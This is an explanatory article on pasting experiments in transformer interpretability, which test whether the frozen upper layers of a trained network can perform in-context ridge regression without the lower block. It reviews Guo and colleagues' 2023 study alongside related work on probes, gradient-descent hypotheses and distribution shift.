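# Pasting experiments: can the upper block of a trained transformer learn on its own?

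## What is a pasting experiment, and what problem does it solve?

A pasting experiment tests whether the later layers of a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can perform a task without the earlier layers. The experimenter cuts the transformer in two at a chosen layer boundary, discards the lower block (the layers before the cut), freezes the weights of the upper block (the layers after it) and gives the upper block a new task. A small trained layer, the adapter, turns the new task's inputs into vectors that the upper block can process. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced the test in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* to check whether the upper layers of a small transformer perform linear regression by themselves. They call the adapter an embedding.

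The test belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. It was first used on regression rather than language because in regression one can calculate the best score any predictor could reach and compare the upper block's score with it.

### Layers and activations

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a short list of numbers in the regression experiments. The network maps each token to a longer vector, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A layer's output vector at one token position is called an activation. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this line of work. It used 12 layers and activations of 256 numbers, and Guo and colleagues kept those sizes. For a prompt of 81 tokens,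 each layer therefore outputs 81 vectors of length 256.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part forms, at every position, weighted mixtures of information from that position and the ones before it. The second part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the activation instead of replacing it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

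h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention is the only way one position can influence another, which matters for the choice of adapter. The upper block receives only the activations at the cut, so any useful results the lower block has computed are somewhere in those vectors.

### Learning a linear rule from a prompt

In-context learning means improving predictions from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights. In a simple version based on linear regression, the experimenter draws a hidden weight vector w and builds a prompt of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where each label is yᵢ = w·xᵢ, possibly with random noise added. The prompt ends with a new x, and the network has to predict its y. Because each prompt uses a new w, the network's fixed weights cannot store the answer, and the network has to work out w, or something equivalent to it,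 from the pairs in the prompt.

Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts of this kind, with 20-dimensional inputs, no noise, and both x and w drawn from a Gaussian distribution that treats all directions alike (an isotropic Gaussian). They scaled squared error so that always guessing zero gives an error of 1. The trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Recalling weight vectors from training would not explain this accuracy. The network had seen 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match would leave an error of about 0.2.

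The natural yardstick for such a network is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a linear rule. It chooses the weight vector that minimizes

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the summed squared error on the examples. The second penalizes long weight vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rows of a matrix X hold the inputs and y lists the labels, the solution is ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

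For Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, ridge regression with the right λ is the Bayes-optimal predictor: no other predictor has a lower risk, that is, a lower average squared error on fresh tasks. The argument is short. Suppose the noise has variance σ² and each entry of w has mean zero and variance τ². For a given w, the probability of the observed labels is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ²). Before any examples, the probability of w itself is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2τ²). Bayes' rule says to multiply the two. Taking the logarithm of the product and multiplying by −2σ² gives, up to a constant,

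Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖²,

which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², the noise variance divided by the weight variance. So the ridge solution is the most probable w. The distribution of w given the examples is again Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and predicting from the mean is what minimizes expected squared error. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) contains the same derivation for Gaussian weights with any mean and covariance.

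A case with one dimension and one example, where x = 1 and τ² = 1, shows what the penalty does. If the noise variance is also 1, the formula shrinks the estimate to ŵ = y/2, because half of the label's value is probably noise. If the noise variance is 0.01, ŵ is about 0.99y.

The Bayes-optimal penalty is σ²/τ² when the objective sums the error over the examples. Guo and colleagues average the error instead but keep the same λ. With an average, the Bayes-optimal penalty is σ²/τ² divided by the number of examples.

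Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared trained transformers with ridge regression on 8-dimensional problems. They varied the noise and the spread of the weights, and in each setting the ridge penalty that best reproduced the network's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one. This is evidence about the network's outputs, but it doesn't show which layers perform the computation.

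The Bayes-optimal predictor depends on how the tasks are generated. If every w comes from a fixed finite list, the best predictor is a weighted average of the vectors on the list, with more weight on those that fit the examples better, rather than ridge regression (*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, 2026). Anyone who gives an upper block a new task therefore has to work out the optimum for that task.

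#### How much can n examples reveal?

Even the best predictor does badly when examples are few, and without noise its error can be calculated exactly. As the noise goes to zero, so does the ridge penalty, and ridge regression becomes minimum-norm least squares, which picks the shortest weight vector w that fits the examples perfectly. In two dimensions, with a single example x = (1, 0) labeled 3, the first entry of w must be 3. The example gives no information about the second entry, and since weights are as likely to be negative as positive, the best guess for it is 0.

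The same reasoning works in 20 dimensions. With n examples, n no greater than 20, the inputs span an n-dimensional subspace. The examples fix the part of w inside that subspace exactly and leave the part outside it unknown, so the best guess for the outside part is zero. How long is the missing part? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the geometric argument: with isotropic Gaussian inputs the subspace points in a random direction, and a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. For a fresh isotropic input, the expected squared error equals the squared length of the missing part. The examples therefore leave a fraction

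1 − n/20

of the label variance unexplained. One example leaves 95 percent, 10 leave half, 19 leave 5 percent, and 20 leave none. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) proves the corresponding limit for large problems, where the number of dimensions and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

Guo and colleagues made the regression problem harder by having the label depend linearly on Φ(x) instead of x. The representation Φ is a nonlinear function that stays the same in every prompt, while w still changes. An efficient solution is to compute Φ(x) for each input, then run linear regression on the results. A transformer could do the first step in its lower layers and the second in its upper ones, but whether a trained transformer does so has to be tested.

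The usual first tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced as a classifier in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The experimenter runs many prompts through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear regression from them to a quantity of interest, such as Φ(x). If the regression predicts the quantity well on held-out prompts, that layer contains the quantity in a form a linear map can extract. Repeating this at each layer shows where the quantity appears and where it fades. Akyürek and colleagues did this for two intermediate results of regression, using small nonlinear probes because they outperformed linear ones. The vector Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the same order as in a textbook calculation.

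A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may detect information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use, or something merely correlated with its target. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by changing the task on which a language network was trained. Probes for a grammatical property, such as tense, scored about the same whether or not the task required that property.

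Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer trained to count objects and found the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the network's answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but the replacement changed the answer.

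The gap also appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used an auxiliary network to break the model's activations down into directions called features, then removed some of them. Removing 16 features that had large weights in the probe and a strong estimated influence on the output flipped 13 percent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that had large weights in the probe but no strong estimated influence flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 at random flipped 1 percent. The probe's weights were therefore better than random selection at identifying the features that drove the answers, but still a poor guide. These results come from one probe in one model, and the exact percentages would probably differ for others.

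The two-stage hypothesis is also difficult to test with a probe alone. A probe might find that the correct regression prediction becomes steadily easier to read through the upper layers. We would expect this if the upper layers perform the regression, but also if the lower layers had already done much of it and the upper layers only finished it. Distinguishing these cases requires removing the lower layers.

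### From the format problem to pasting

The direct test would be to give the upper block an ordinary regression problem. This fails because the upper block can only use input in the format that its lower block produces. In the networks described above, a raw input has 20 numbers and an activation has 256. Padding the input with zeros would fix the length but not the arrangement. During training, the upper layers adjusted to activations in which particular information lies along particular directions, at a particular scale and at particular positions. That arrangement need not be simple. In a raw prompt, for example, x and y occupy separate tokens, whereas in a transformer that Guo and colleagues construct on paper, the lower layers copy each Φ(x) to the next position, so that it is beside its label when the regression begins.

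If the upper block failed on raw inputs, the failure might only mean that the inputs were in the wrong format. Sending them through the original lower block would fix the format, but it would also bring back the layers that the test is meant to exclude.

Pasting gets around this by learning the format. It uses a frozen upper block U, an adapter E and a new task T. U keeps its trained weights, including the final map that turns its last activation into a prediction. T is a task that U should be able to solve if the hypothesis is right; for a suspected regression block, T is plain linear regression with no representation. E takes a prompt from T and outputs one vector per token, of the length that U requires. The experimenter trains E to minimize the squared error of the prediction U(E(prompt)) on T. The error signal passes back through U, but only the weights of E change.

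The adapter has to be weak, or it might solve the task itself. The safest choice is a linear map applied to each token separately. It cannot estimate w, because it cannot combine examples, and it cannot store w in its weights, because w changes with every prompt. Any improvement with more examples must therefore come from U. An adapter with an attention layer can better imitate the lost format, for example by moving x next to y, but it can also combine examples, so some of the learning might happen in the adapter. Guo and colleagues tried both kinds.

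A single score for U with E means little, so a pasting experiment compares four risks on the same task T:

| Predictor | What training on T changes | What its risk indicates |
|---|---|---|
| U with E | E only | The result under test |
| E alone, with its own output map | E and the output map | How much the adapter can learn without U |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | Nothing; it is a formula | The lowest risk possible |
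| Always guessing zero | Nothing | The cost of ignoring the examples |

Without using the examples, the best guess is zero, because the weights average to zero. The risk of this guess is the variance of the labels. The results favor the hypothesis if U with E has a risk close to the Bayes-optimal risk and E alone has a risk close to that of guessing zero. If E alone also does well, the experiment provides little evidence about U.

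The comparison also has to hold the number of examples fixed. In the noise-free, 20-dimensional problem with label variance 1, a risk of 0.52 is nearly optimal after 10 examples, when the lowest achievable risk is 0.5, but poor after 20, when it is 0. Similarly, a risk averaged over a whole prompt has to be compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor's average. Over 41 successive predictions, made after 0 to 40 examples, that average is 0.256 because even the optimal predictor has too few examples to predict accurately at the start.

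A bad score is harder to interpret than a good one. It may mean that U cannot do regression without its lower block, or that U can but E was too simple to produce the format U needs. Trying a somewhat stronger adapter can help distinguish these cases, but it also gives E more capacity to do the regression itself.

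## How was the original experiment done, and what did it find?

Guo and colleagues posted the experiment in October 2023 and published the final version at ICLR in 2024. They trained a 12-layer transformer on regression with a fixed representation, used linear probes to estimate where the regression began, and cut the network after layer 4. The upper eight layers came close to the Bayes-optimal risk on plain linear regression when the adapter was one trained transformer layer. With linear adapters, the same layers did better than guessing but fell short of the optimum.

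### The training task

In the original task, each label is

yᵢ = w·Φ(xᵢ) + σzᵢ.

As before, w changes with every prompt while Φ stays fixed. The last term is noise, where zᵢ is a standard Gaussian random number and σ sets the noise level.

Guo and colleagues used a small random neural network with L layers for Φ. Each layer multiplies its input by a different fixed matrix and applies a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive entries and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Φ(x) is the last layer's output divided by its length. The matrices are random and orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it when the input and output have the same dimension. The inputs have 20 dimensions. The experiments used depths L from 1 to 4, representations with D = 5, 20 or 80 dimensions, and noise levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.5.

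Dividing by the length fixes the scale of the labels. Each entry of w has variance 1 and Φ(x) has length 1, so w·Φ(x) has variance 1 for any D. The noise raises the label variance to 1 + σ², or 1.01 when σ = 0.1.

The network can store Φ in its weights but has to estimate w in context. Other work had often treated these two kinds of learning as competing, but this task requires both at once.

The network has 12 layers, each with 8 attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel). A prompt contains 41 pairs, with each x and each y in its own token. The network predicts y at every x token, so each prompt yields 41 predictions, made after 0 to 40 examples. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no prediction can use its own label. Training minimized the squared error averaged over all 41 predictions. It ran for 300,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, about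 19 million prompts in total.

The trained networks matched the risk of ridge regression on Φ(x), which is Bayes-optimal here, in every setting of depth, dimension and noise that Guo and colleagues plotted. In tests with harder representations, the networks still matched the optimal risk when Φ had 8, 12 or 16 layers or was a simple function of each entry, such as a square or an exponential. Their risk was slightly above optimal when the representations had 100 to 300 dimensions.

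These scores show that the whole network solves the task, but not that it does so in two stages.

### What Theorem 1 predicts

To get a more specific hypothesis, Guo and colleagues constructed a transformer by hand. They proved that some choice of weights makes a transformer approximate ridge regression on Φ(x) at every position in the prompt (Theorem 1), and in the proof they specified what each layer does.

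The first L + 1 layers compute Φ(xᵢ) at each x token. The next layer copies Φ(xᵢ) to the following token, which contains yᵢ. The copying uses a single attention head that works by position. When the token at position k looks back at position l, the head's attention weight is proportional to

1 − (k − l − 1)²

if this number is positive, and is zero otherwise. For whole-number positions it is positive only when l = k − 1, so each token receives information only from the token just before it. The copying is necessary because the regression step multiplies each label by its own representation, which an attention head can't easily do while the two are in separate tokens.

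The remaining layers perform ridge regression by gradient descent, a method that starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Each x token stores its own estimate of w, which starts at zero. One attention layer performs one update:

w ← w − η[(1/n) Σⱼ (w·Φ(xⱼ) − yⱼ)Φ(xⱼ) + λw].

The sum runs over the n examples before that token, and η is the step size. The difference w·Φ(xⱼ) − yⱼ is the current estimate's error on example j, and the term λw, which comes from the ridge penalty, shrinks the estimate. For example, with one dimension, one example where Φ(x) = 1 and y = 3, no penalty and a step size of 0.5, the estimate goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, halving its distance from 3 with each layer. A final layer multiplies the estimate by Φ(x) to produce the prediction.

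If trained networks work this way, probes should be able to decode Φ(x) at the x tokens first and at the y tokens slightly later. The ridge prediction should then become easier to decode with each layer. With L = 3, the construction finishes computing Φ(x) at layer 4, copies it at layer 5 and begins the regression at layer 6.

The theorem is a much weaker guide to the number of layers. To guarantee a prediction within ε of the ridge prediction, the proof uses

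3κ ln(B/2ε)

gradient steps, rounded up. For representations of length 1, κ = 1 + 1/λ. B is a bound equal to at least twice the length of the ridge solution, so about 10 in this task. At noise 0.1, λ is 0.01 and κ is 101, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes almost 1,200 layers. At noise 0.5 it takes about 60. The real network has 12 layers in total. Its width and number of heads are sufficient, since the construction needs only 70 numbers per activation and 5 heads when D = 20. The layer count is a worst-case guarantee, and typical prompts may need far fewer steps, but the theorem doesn't explain how eight layers could be enough.

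The theorem also does not guarantee that training will find this solution. Its construction replaces the usual softmax attention weights, which are always positive and sum to 1, with a simpler formula that can make weights exactly zero.

### Choosing the cut

Guo and colleagues ran 2,560 prompts through each trained network and fitted linear probes at every layer, holding out 256 prompts to measure the error. They fitted separate probes for Φ(xᵢ) at the x tokens, Φ(xᵢ) at the y tokens, and the optimal ridge prediction at the x tokens. They repeated the procedure three times and averaged the errors.

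As predicted, the error in reading Φ(x) fell through the lower layers and then rose, while the error for the ridge prediction fell steadily from layer to layer. At the x tokens, Φ(x) was easiest to read after layers 1, 3, 4 and 5 for representations of depth 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, while the construction needs 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers. At the y tokens, Φ(x) appeared later, at layers 5 and 6, and with a larger error, so the copying seems to lose some information.

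The network does not match the construction as closely when Φ is deeper. When Φ had 8, 12 or 16 layers, the probes suggested that the network stopped computing Φ at about layer 7 and began the regression at layer 8. A network that needed one of its own layers for each layer of Φ could not begin the regression that early. The two-stage order therefore seems to hold more widely than the layer-by-layer account of how the network computes Φ.

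The order also took time to emerge in training. In a network with L = 2 and D = 10, probes could not recover the representation after 2,000 training steps. After 5,000 steps, the lower and upper layers had begun to differ, and the pattern across layers had changed little by 10,000.

For the pasting experiment, Guo and colleagues chose a network with L = 3, D = 20 and noise 0.1. With D = 20, the raw inputs of the new task have the same dimension as the representation they replace. The probe for Φ(x) at the x tokens had its lowest error after layer 4, so they conjectured that layers 1 to 4 computed the representation and layers 5 to 12 performed the regression, and they cut the network between layers 4 and 5.

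This cut probably leaves the copying in the upper block. The construction copies Φ(x) at layer 5, and the probes found Φ(x) at the y tokens at layers 5 and 6, both after the cut. If so, the upper block matches each representation with its label as well as doing the regression, which affects what to expect from the different adapters.

### The pasting, step by step

The experimenters discarded layers 1 to 4 and froze layers 5 to 12, along with the original output map. They then replaced the task with

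yᵢ = w·xᵢ + σzᵢ,

which is ordinary linear regression in 20 dimensions with the same noise level. The prompts still had 41 pairs, and the training objective and method were the same as for the original network, except that only the adapter's weights changed.

They tried three adapters:

| Adapter | Vector for an x token | Vector for a y token | Result at noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | W[x; 0] | W[0; y] | Better than trivial, but suboptimal |
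| Linear with copying | W[x; 0] | W[x; y] | Slightly better than linear, but suboptimal |
| One transformer layer | Output of attention and an MLP | Output of attention and an MLP | Close to optimal |

Here [x; 0] is the list of 20 inputs followed by a zero, and W is a trained matrix with 256 rows and 21 columns. The linear adapter has the least freedom because it maps every label to a multiple of one fixed vector and cannot move information between tokens. The copying version includes x in the token that contains its label, which imitates the format Theorem 1 uses just before the regression. This copying is written into the input by hand, so the adapter doesn't have to learn it.

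The transformer-layer adapter first maps each raw token to 256 numbers, then applies a complete transformer layer, including attention. It is far larger than the linear adapters, since W has 5,376 weights and a transformer layer of this width with GPT-2's usual proportions has nearly 800,000.

Guo and colleagues trained a single transformer layer on the same task without the upper block, to check how much of the regression such an adapter could do by itself. Its risk was about 1.01, which they call trivial. They attribute the failure to the input format, in which x and y occupy separate tokens. They concluded that the upper block did most of the in-context learning, because the layer learned almost nothing alone but came close to the optimum when joined to the upper block. They did not report a control in which the adapter was joined to a random, untrained upper block.

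The linear adapters scored worse than the transformer layer, but they give clearer evidence about the frozen layers because neither adapter can estimate w. If the transformer layer is not doing part of the regression, its better score suggests that the linear adapters scored worse because they could not produce the right format.

Copying x by hand helped only slightly, as one would expect if the upper block already does the copying in layers 5 and 6. Position information might also matter. The paper's main text describes an input format that includes each token's position, but the appendix formats for the two linear adapters contain only x and y. Without positions, an upper block that receives x and y in separate tokens would have more trouble matching them. A repeat of the experiment should specify whether the inputs include positions.

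The transformer-layer adapter did equally well whether its layer started from random weights or from the weights of the original layer 4, so its good score did not depend on reusing a trained piece of the lower block. Guo and colleagues also repeated the pasting with a network trained at noise 0.5 and reported mostly the same pattern. The published pasting results come from these two trained networks, which have the same representation depth and dimension, and include no other cuts.

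### Reading the scores

Apart from the value of 1.01, the pasting results appear only as curves of squared error against the number of examples. Readers need the scale of the labels to interpret these curves, but the appendix on pasting doesn't fully specify it.

The value 1.01 makes sense if the inputs have length 1, because a predictor that always guesses zero would then have exactly that risk. The variance of w·x would be 1, as it was for w·Φ(x), and the noise would add 0.1² = 0.01. But according to the paper, all experiments draw x from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, where the squared length of x averages 20. Without rescaling, the label variance would be 20.01. The experimenters probably rescaled the inputs to length 1, or rescaled w to the same effect, although the appendix mentions neither.

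They may instead have left the inputs alone and divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, as Garg and colleagues did. The trivial risk would then be 20.01/20, or about 1.0005, which rounds to 1.00. The repeat at noise 0.5 also counts against this explanation. Under this scaling, the optimal curve would fall to about 0.03, but the lowest value marked on the error axis is 0.2. An axis starting around 0.2 fits labels of variance 1 plus noise, because no predictor could then get below the noise variance of 0.25.

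If the inputs do have length 1, one can calculate the optimal risk. After n examples, the remaining uncertainty about w has covariance σ²(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹, where the rows of X are the inputs so far. A new input points in a random direction, so the uncertainty adds on average one twentieth of the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) to the error. The optimal risk is therefore

σ² + (σ²/20) · E[trace((XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹)],

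where E is the average over random inputs. With no examples, this equals 1 + σ², or 1.01 at noise 0.1. For that noise level, the optimum is about 0.52 after 10 examples, 0.1 after 20 and 0.02 after 40. Half of the final 0.02 is noise in the label itself, which no predictor can remove.

The choice of baseline matters most at the end of the prompt. The ridge formula printed in the paper averages the error without adjusting λ, which makes the penalty n times too strong. After 40 examples, that formula would give a risk of about 0.1, roughly five times the optimum. Guo and colleagues call their baseline optimal, and the code may well use the correct penalty. But if the plotted baseline came from the printed formula, "nearly optimal" would be a much weaker result.

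### What the authors concluded

Guo and colleagues concluded that the upper layers can perform nearly optimal linear regression "in (nearly-)isolation". The qualification is appropriate because the best result needed an adapter with attention. They present the experiment as stronger evidence than probing provides that the upper block is a good in-context learner. They also compare it to causal interventions, which change something inside a network and observe the effect, and note that more convincing explanations of a network's mechanism may require such methods.

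They acknowledge as a limitation that the data are synthetic and the representations idealized, and they suggest similar studies on more realistic data. They leave open how the regression layers work internally.

In two more complicated settings, their evidence for separate stages comes from probes rather than pasting. In one, each prompt used one of several representations, and the network was not told which. The optimal method runs ridge regression with every representation and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the representations that fit the examples better. Networks performed nearly as well as this method. In a network trained on three representations at noise 0.1, the ridge predictions became easier to read from layer 4 onward, while the weights for combining them suddenly became readable at layer 10.

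At noise 0.1, a probe at the last layer recovered the prediction for the representation in use with an error of 0.01, and the predictions for the other two with errors of 0.12 to 0.19. At noise 0.5, it recovered all three with errors of 0.01 to 0.03. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the network stops unpromising regressions early when noise is low, but completes all of them and then selects among them when noise is high. An upper block from such a network would have to select a representation as well as perform regression, so pasting it onto plain linear regression would test only part of what it does.

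The other setting was a dynamical system, a sequence in which each vector depends on the few before it. The network had to predict the next vector from Φ, a fixed representation of the last k vectors, and a linear rule that changed with each prompt. In theory, this takes two rounds of copying. The first brings the recent inputs together so that the network can compute Φ, and the second moves each value of Φ one position forward, next to the vector it helps predict. With k = 3, the probes found both rounds. The two preceding inputs could be read from the current token at layers 3 and 4. At later layers, the previous position's representation could be read there too, but those from further back could not. This is good evidence for the predicted format, because a network that mixed information from all earlier tokens would probably have made the older representations readable as well.

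### Has anyone repeated it?

There appears to be no published repeat of the pasting experiment, either on the same task with new networks or with different cuts. In later theoretical work, *In-Context Learning with Representations*, Yang et al. study a similar regression problem, in which labels are built from a fixed set of basis functions, with noise and sometimes too few examples to determine the underlying function. They prove that training a shallow transformer with several attention heads converges to the lowest possible training loss, and that the trained network effectively performs ridge regression. This goes beyond Theorem 1, which covers only what a transformer could do, by showing what training finds. But it does not test whether part of a deeper network can do the regression alone.

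*Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), from the same month as the original, reports a more closely related experiment. The experimenters froze GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and gave it learning problems whose inputs were strings of zeros and ones. They replaced its word embedding with a small trained network and added another to produce the answer. As in pasting, a frozen transformer received a new kind of input through a trained adapter. But they kept all the transformer's layers and also trained the output network. The experiment tests whether a pretrained language model contains mechanisms useful for these problems, but not whether they are in its upper layers.

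## What kind of learner is the isolated block?

Calling the upper block a learner could mean that its predictions improve with examples about as fast as possible on problems like those in the test, that it carries out a recognizable algorithm such as gradient descent, or that it solves linear regression whatever the scale and distribution of the inputs. A near-optimal pasting score directly supports the first claim, but the other two need other evidence.

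In language models, in-context learning often means recognizing a familiar task. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) traced how Google's Gemma-2 2B completes lists such as countries and their capitals. The model still performed well when they replaced the information flowing from the examples with information from other examples of the same task. A regression block should fail that test, because examples from a prompt with a different w imply a different answer.

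### What near-optimal risk establishes

For squared error, the Bayes-optimal prediction m is the mean of y given everything in the prompt. For any other prediction f,

(y − f)² = (y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(y − m)(m − f).

Now average over the labels y that could follow a given prompt. Both m and f depend only on the prompt, so m − f stays fixed, while y − m averages to zero by the definition of m. The last term therefore vanishes. Averaging over prompts gives

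risk of f − Bayes-optimal risk = average of (f − m)².

Suppose the pasted block had a risk of 0.03 after 40 examples, where the optimum is 0.02. Its predictions would then differ from the optimal ones by a root-mean-square of 0.1, on labels with a standard deviation of about 1. Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with textbook algorithms using the same kind of measure, which they call squared prediction difference.

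The identity concerns an average over the tested distribution, so a predictor that is off by 1 on one prompt in a hundred and perfect on the rest also has an excess risk of 0.01. Unusual prompts can matter. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites earlier work on adversarial attacks, which alter a prompt to cause large errors. In linear regression, these attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical algorithms, and even between transformers trained from different random seeds.

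We also can't determine from the identity how the block computes its predictions. If two predictors each exceed the optimal risk by at most ε, the mean squared difference between them is at most 4ε. The closer both are to optimal, the harder it is to tell from their outputs which algorithm produced them.

### Which algorithm do trained transformers use?

The construction in Theorem 1 uses plain gradient descent, which converges slowly in directions where the inputs vary little. In a large random problem with twice as many examples as dimensions, the variance of the inputs is about 34 times as large in the most variable direction as in the least. The best constant step size removes about 6 percent of the error in the slowest direction per step, leaving 62 percent after eight steps. Most directions converge faster, and varying the step size helps, but eight layers are not many for plain gradient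 descent.

Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix P, which can allow larger steps in directions where plain gradient descent converges slowly. With P = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹, a single step from zero reaches the ridge solution for the averaged error. Computing this inverse for every prompt is most of the computation in regression, but a network can store a fixed P that suits typical training inputs.

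A closed-form method computes the inverse itself. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform an update based on the Sherman–Morrison formula, which adds one example x to a matrix A whose inverse is already available:

(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

Their construction needs activations whose size grows with the square of the input dimension, while their gradient-descent construction needs only linear growth. In 20 dimensions, a symmetric matrix has 210 distinct entries, which would fill most of a 256-number activation. This makes the method hard to fit into the pasted block but does not rule it out.

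#### The evidence for gradient descent

Akyürek and colleagues found that trained transformers closely matched ordinary least squares on noise-free, 8-dimensional problems, and matched a single gradient step much less well. A single step is therefore not a good description of these transformers, but many steps could be, because they also converge to least squares. The best-matching algorithm also changed with the network's depth.

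The best evidence for gradient descent comes from a single layer with linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues (2022) compared such a layer with one step of gradient descent. After training, the two responded to input changes in the same way (cosine similarity of 1). Their errors also matched on prompts of 5 to 50 examples, although the layer had trained only on prompts of 10. Deeper linear networks matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs and has one extra parameter to tune, but they did not match plain gradient descent. Networks with softmax attention matched less well.

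The blog post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* argues that these results show much less than they seem to, because two models can have the same loss and make the same predictions with different algorithms, and the extra parameter in GD++ makes a good fit easier to find. It also argues that the single-layer match was almost inevitable, because one gradient step on a linear model is a linear transformation. That objection seems too strong, since a layer that can represent a gradient step won't necessarily learn one. Ahn and colleagues (2023) proved that the best weights for their training objective perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, though only for a simplified network.

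#### The evidence for a closed-form solution

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, looked for a closed-form solution in very small transformers, with two layers of linear attention and activations of four numbers. The task was to fit a line with an intercept. The least-squares prediction at a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the labels. Linear attention can multiply and add but cannot divide. Hagiwara therefore built a network that divides by V using layer normalization, the rescaling step that divides an activation by its standard deviation.

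If a trained network does the same, the reciprocal of that standard deviation should track 1/V. Over 1,000 prompts, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of ten training runs and ranged from 0.22 to 0.82 in the others. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.97 and an error of 0.000058. But the run with the highest correlation, 0.99, had a slightly higher error than a run with a correlation of 0.35, so accuracy did not depend on using normalization this way.

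Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size reached an error of 0.000061, almost the same as the best network's. The evidence for a closed-form solution therefore comes from the network's internals and its size, since two layers may be too few for four gradient steps. Hagiwara suggests that larger networks might use gradient descent instead. Training may also have favored the closed form, because the networks learned to reproduce least-squares predictions rather than noisy labels, and a penalty pushed unneeded output weights toward zero.

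Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, conclude that there is no clear consensus on which algorithm full transformers use. There is even less evidence about the pasted block. The ridge prediction became steadily easier to read from one upper layer to the next, which is consistent with any iterative method, including preconditioned gradient descent.

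### Does the learning carry over to other distributions?

The algorithm matters for generality. In the linear-attention layer that Lu and colleagues analyze, the estimate of w is roughly

P · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where the network stores P in its weights. With zero-mean inputs, the average on the right is Sw in expectation, where S is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Training makes P close to S⁻¹, so the estimate is close to w. If the inputs then double in size while w stays the same, S quadruples and the estimate becomes about 4w, whereas ordinary least squares would still return w. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work that found this weakness: linear transformers came close to the Bayes-optimal risk on their training distribution but were not robust to changes in the inputs.

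Transformers with softmax attention also fail outside their training range. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained networks on noise-free polynomials, using the same network size as Guo and colleagues. In the simplest case, each label was ax + b, with a, b and x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They then tested the networks with a and b drawn from wider ranges and x from the same range as before. The table compares the transformer's squared error with that of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves. When a and b are drawn between −r and r, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 4r²/9.

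| Range of a and b in the test | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000022 | 0.44 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.000094 | 1.8 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.00021 | 4.0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.00067 | 11.1 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.0023 | 44.4 |

The larger labels do not explain the failure, because the transformer's error rises from 0.002 percent to 61 percent of the error from guessing zero. Ordinary least squares remains exact throughout. Networks trained on polynomials of degree 2 to 6 fail in much the same way, as does a network trained on nonlinear functions of 10 inputs.

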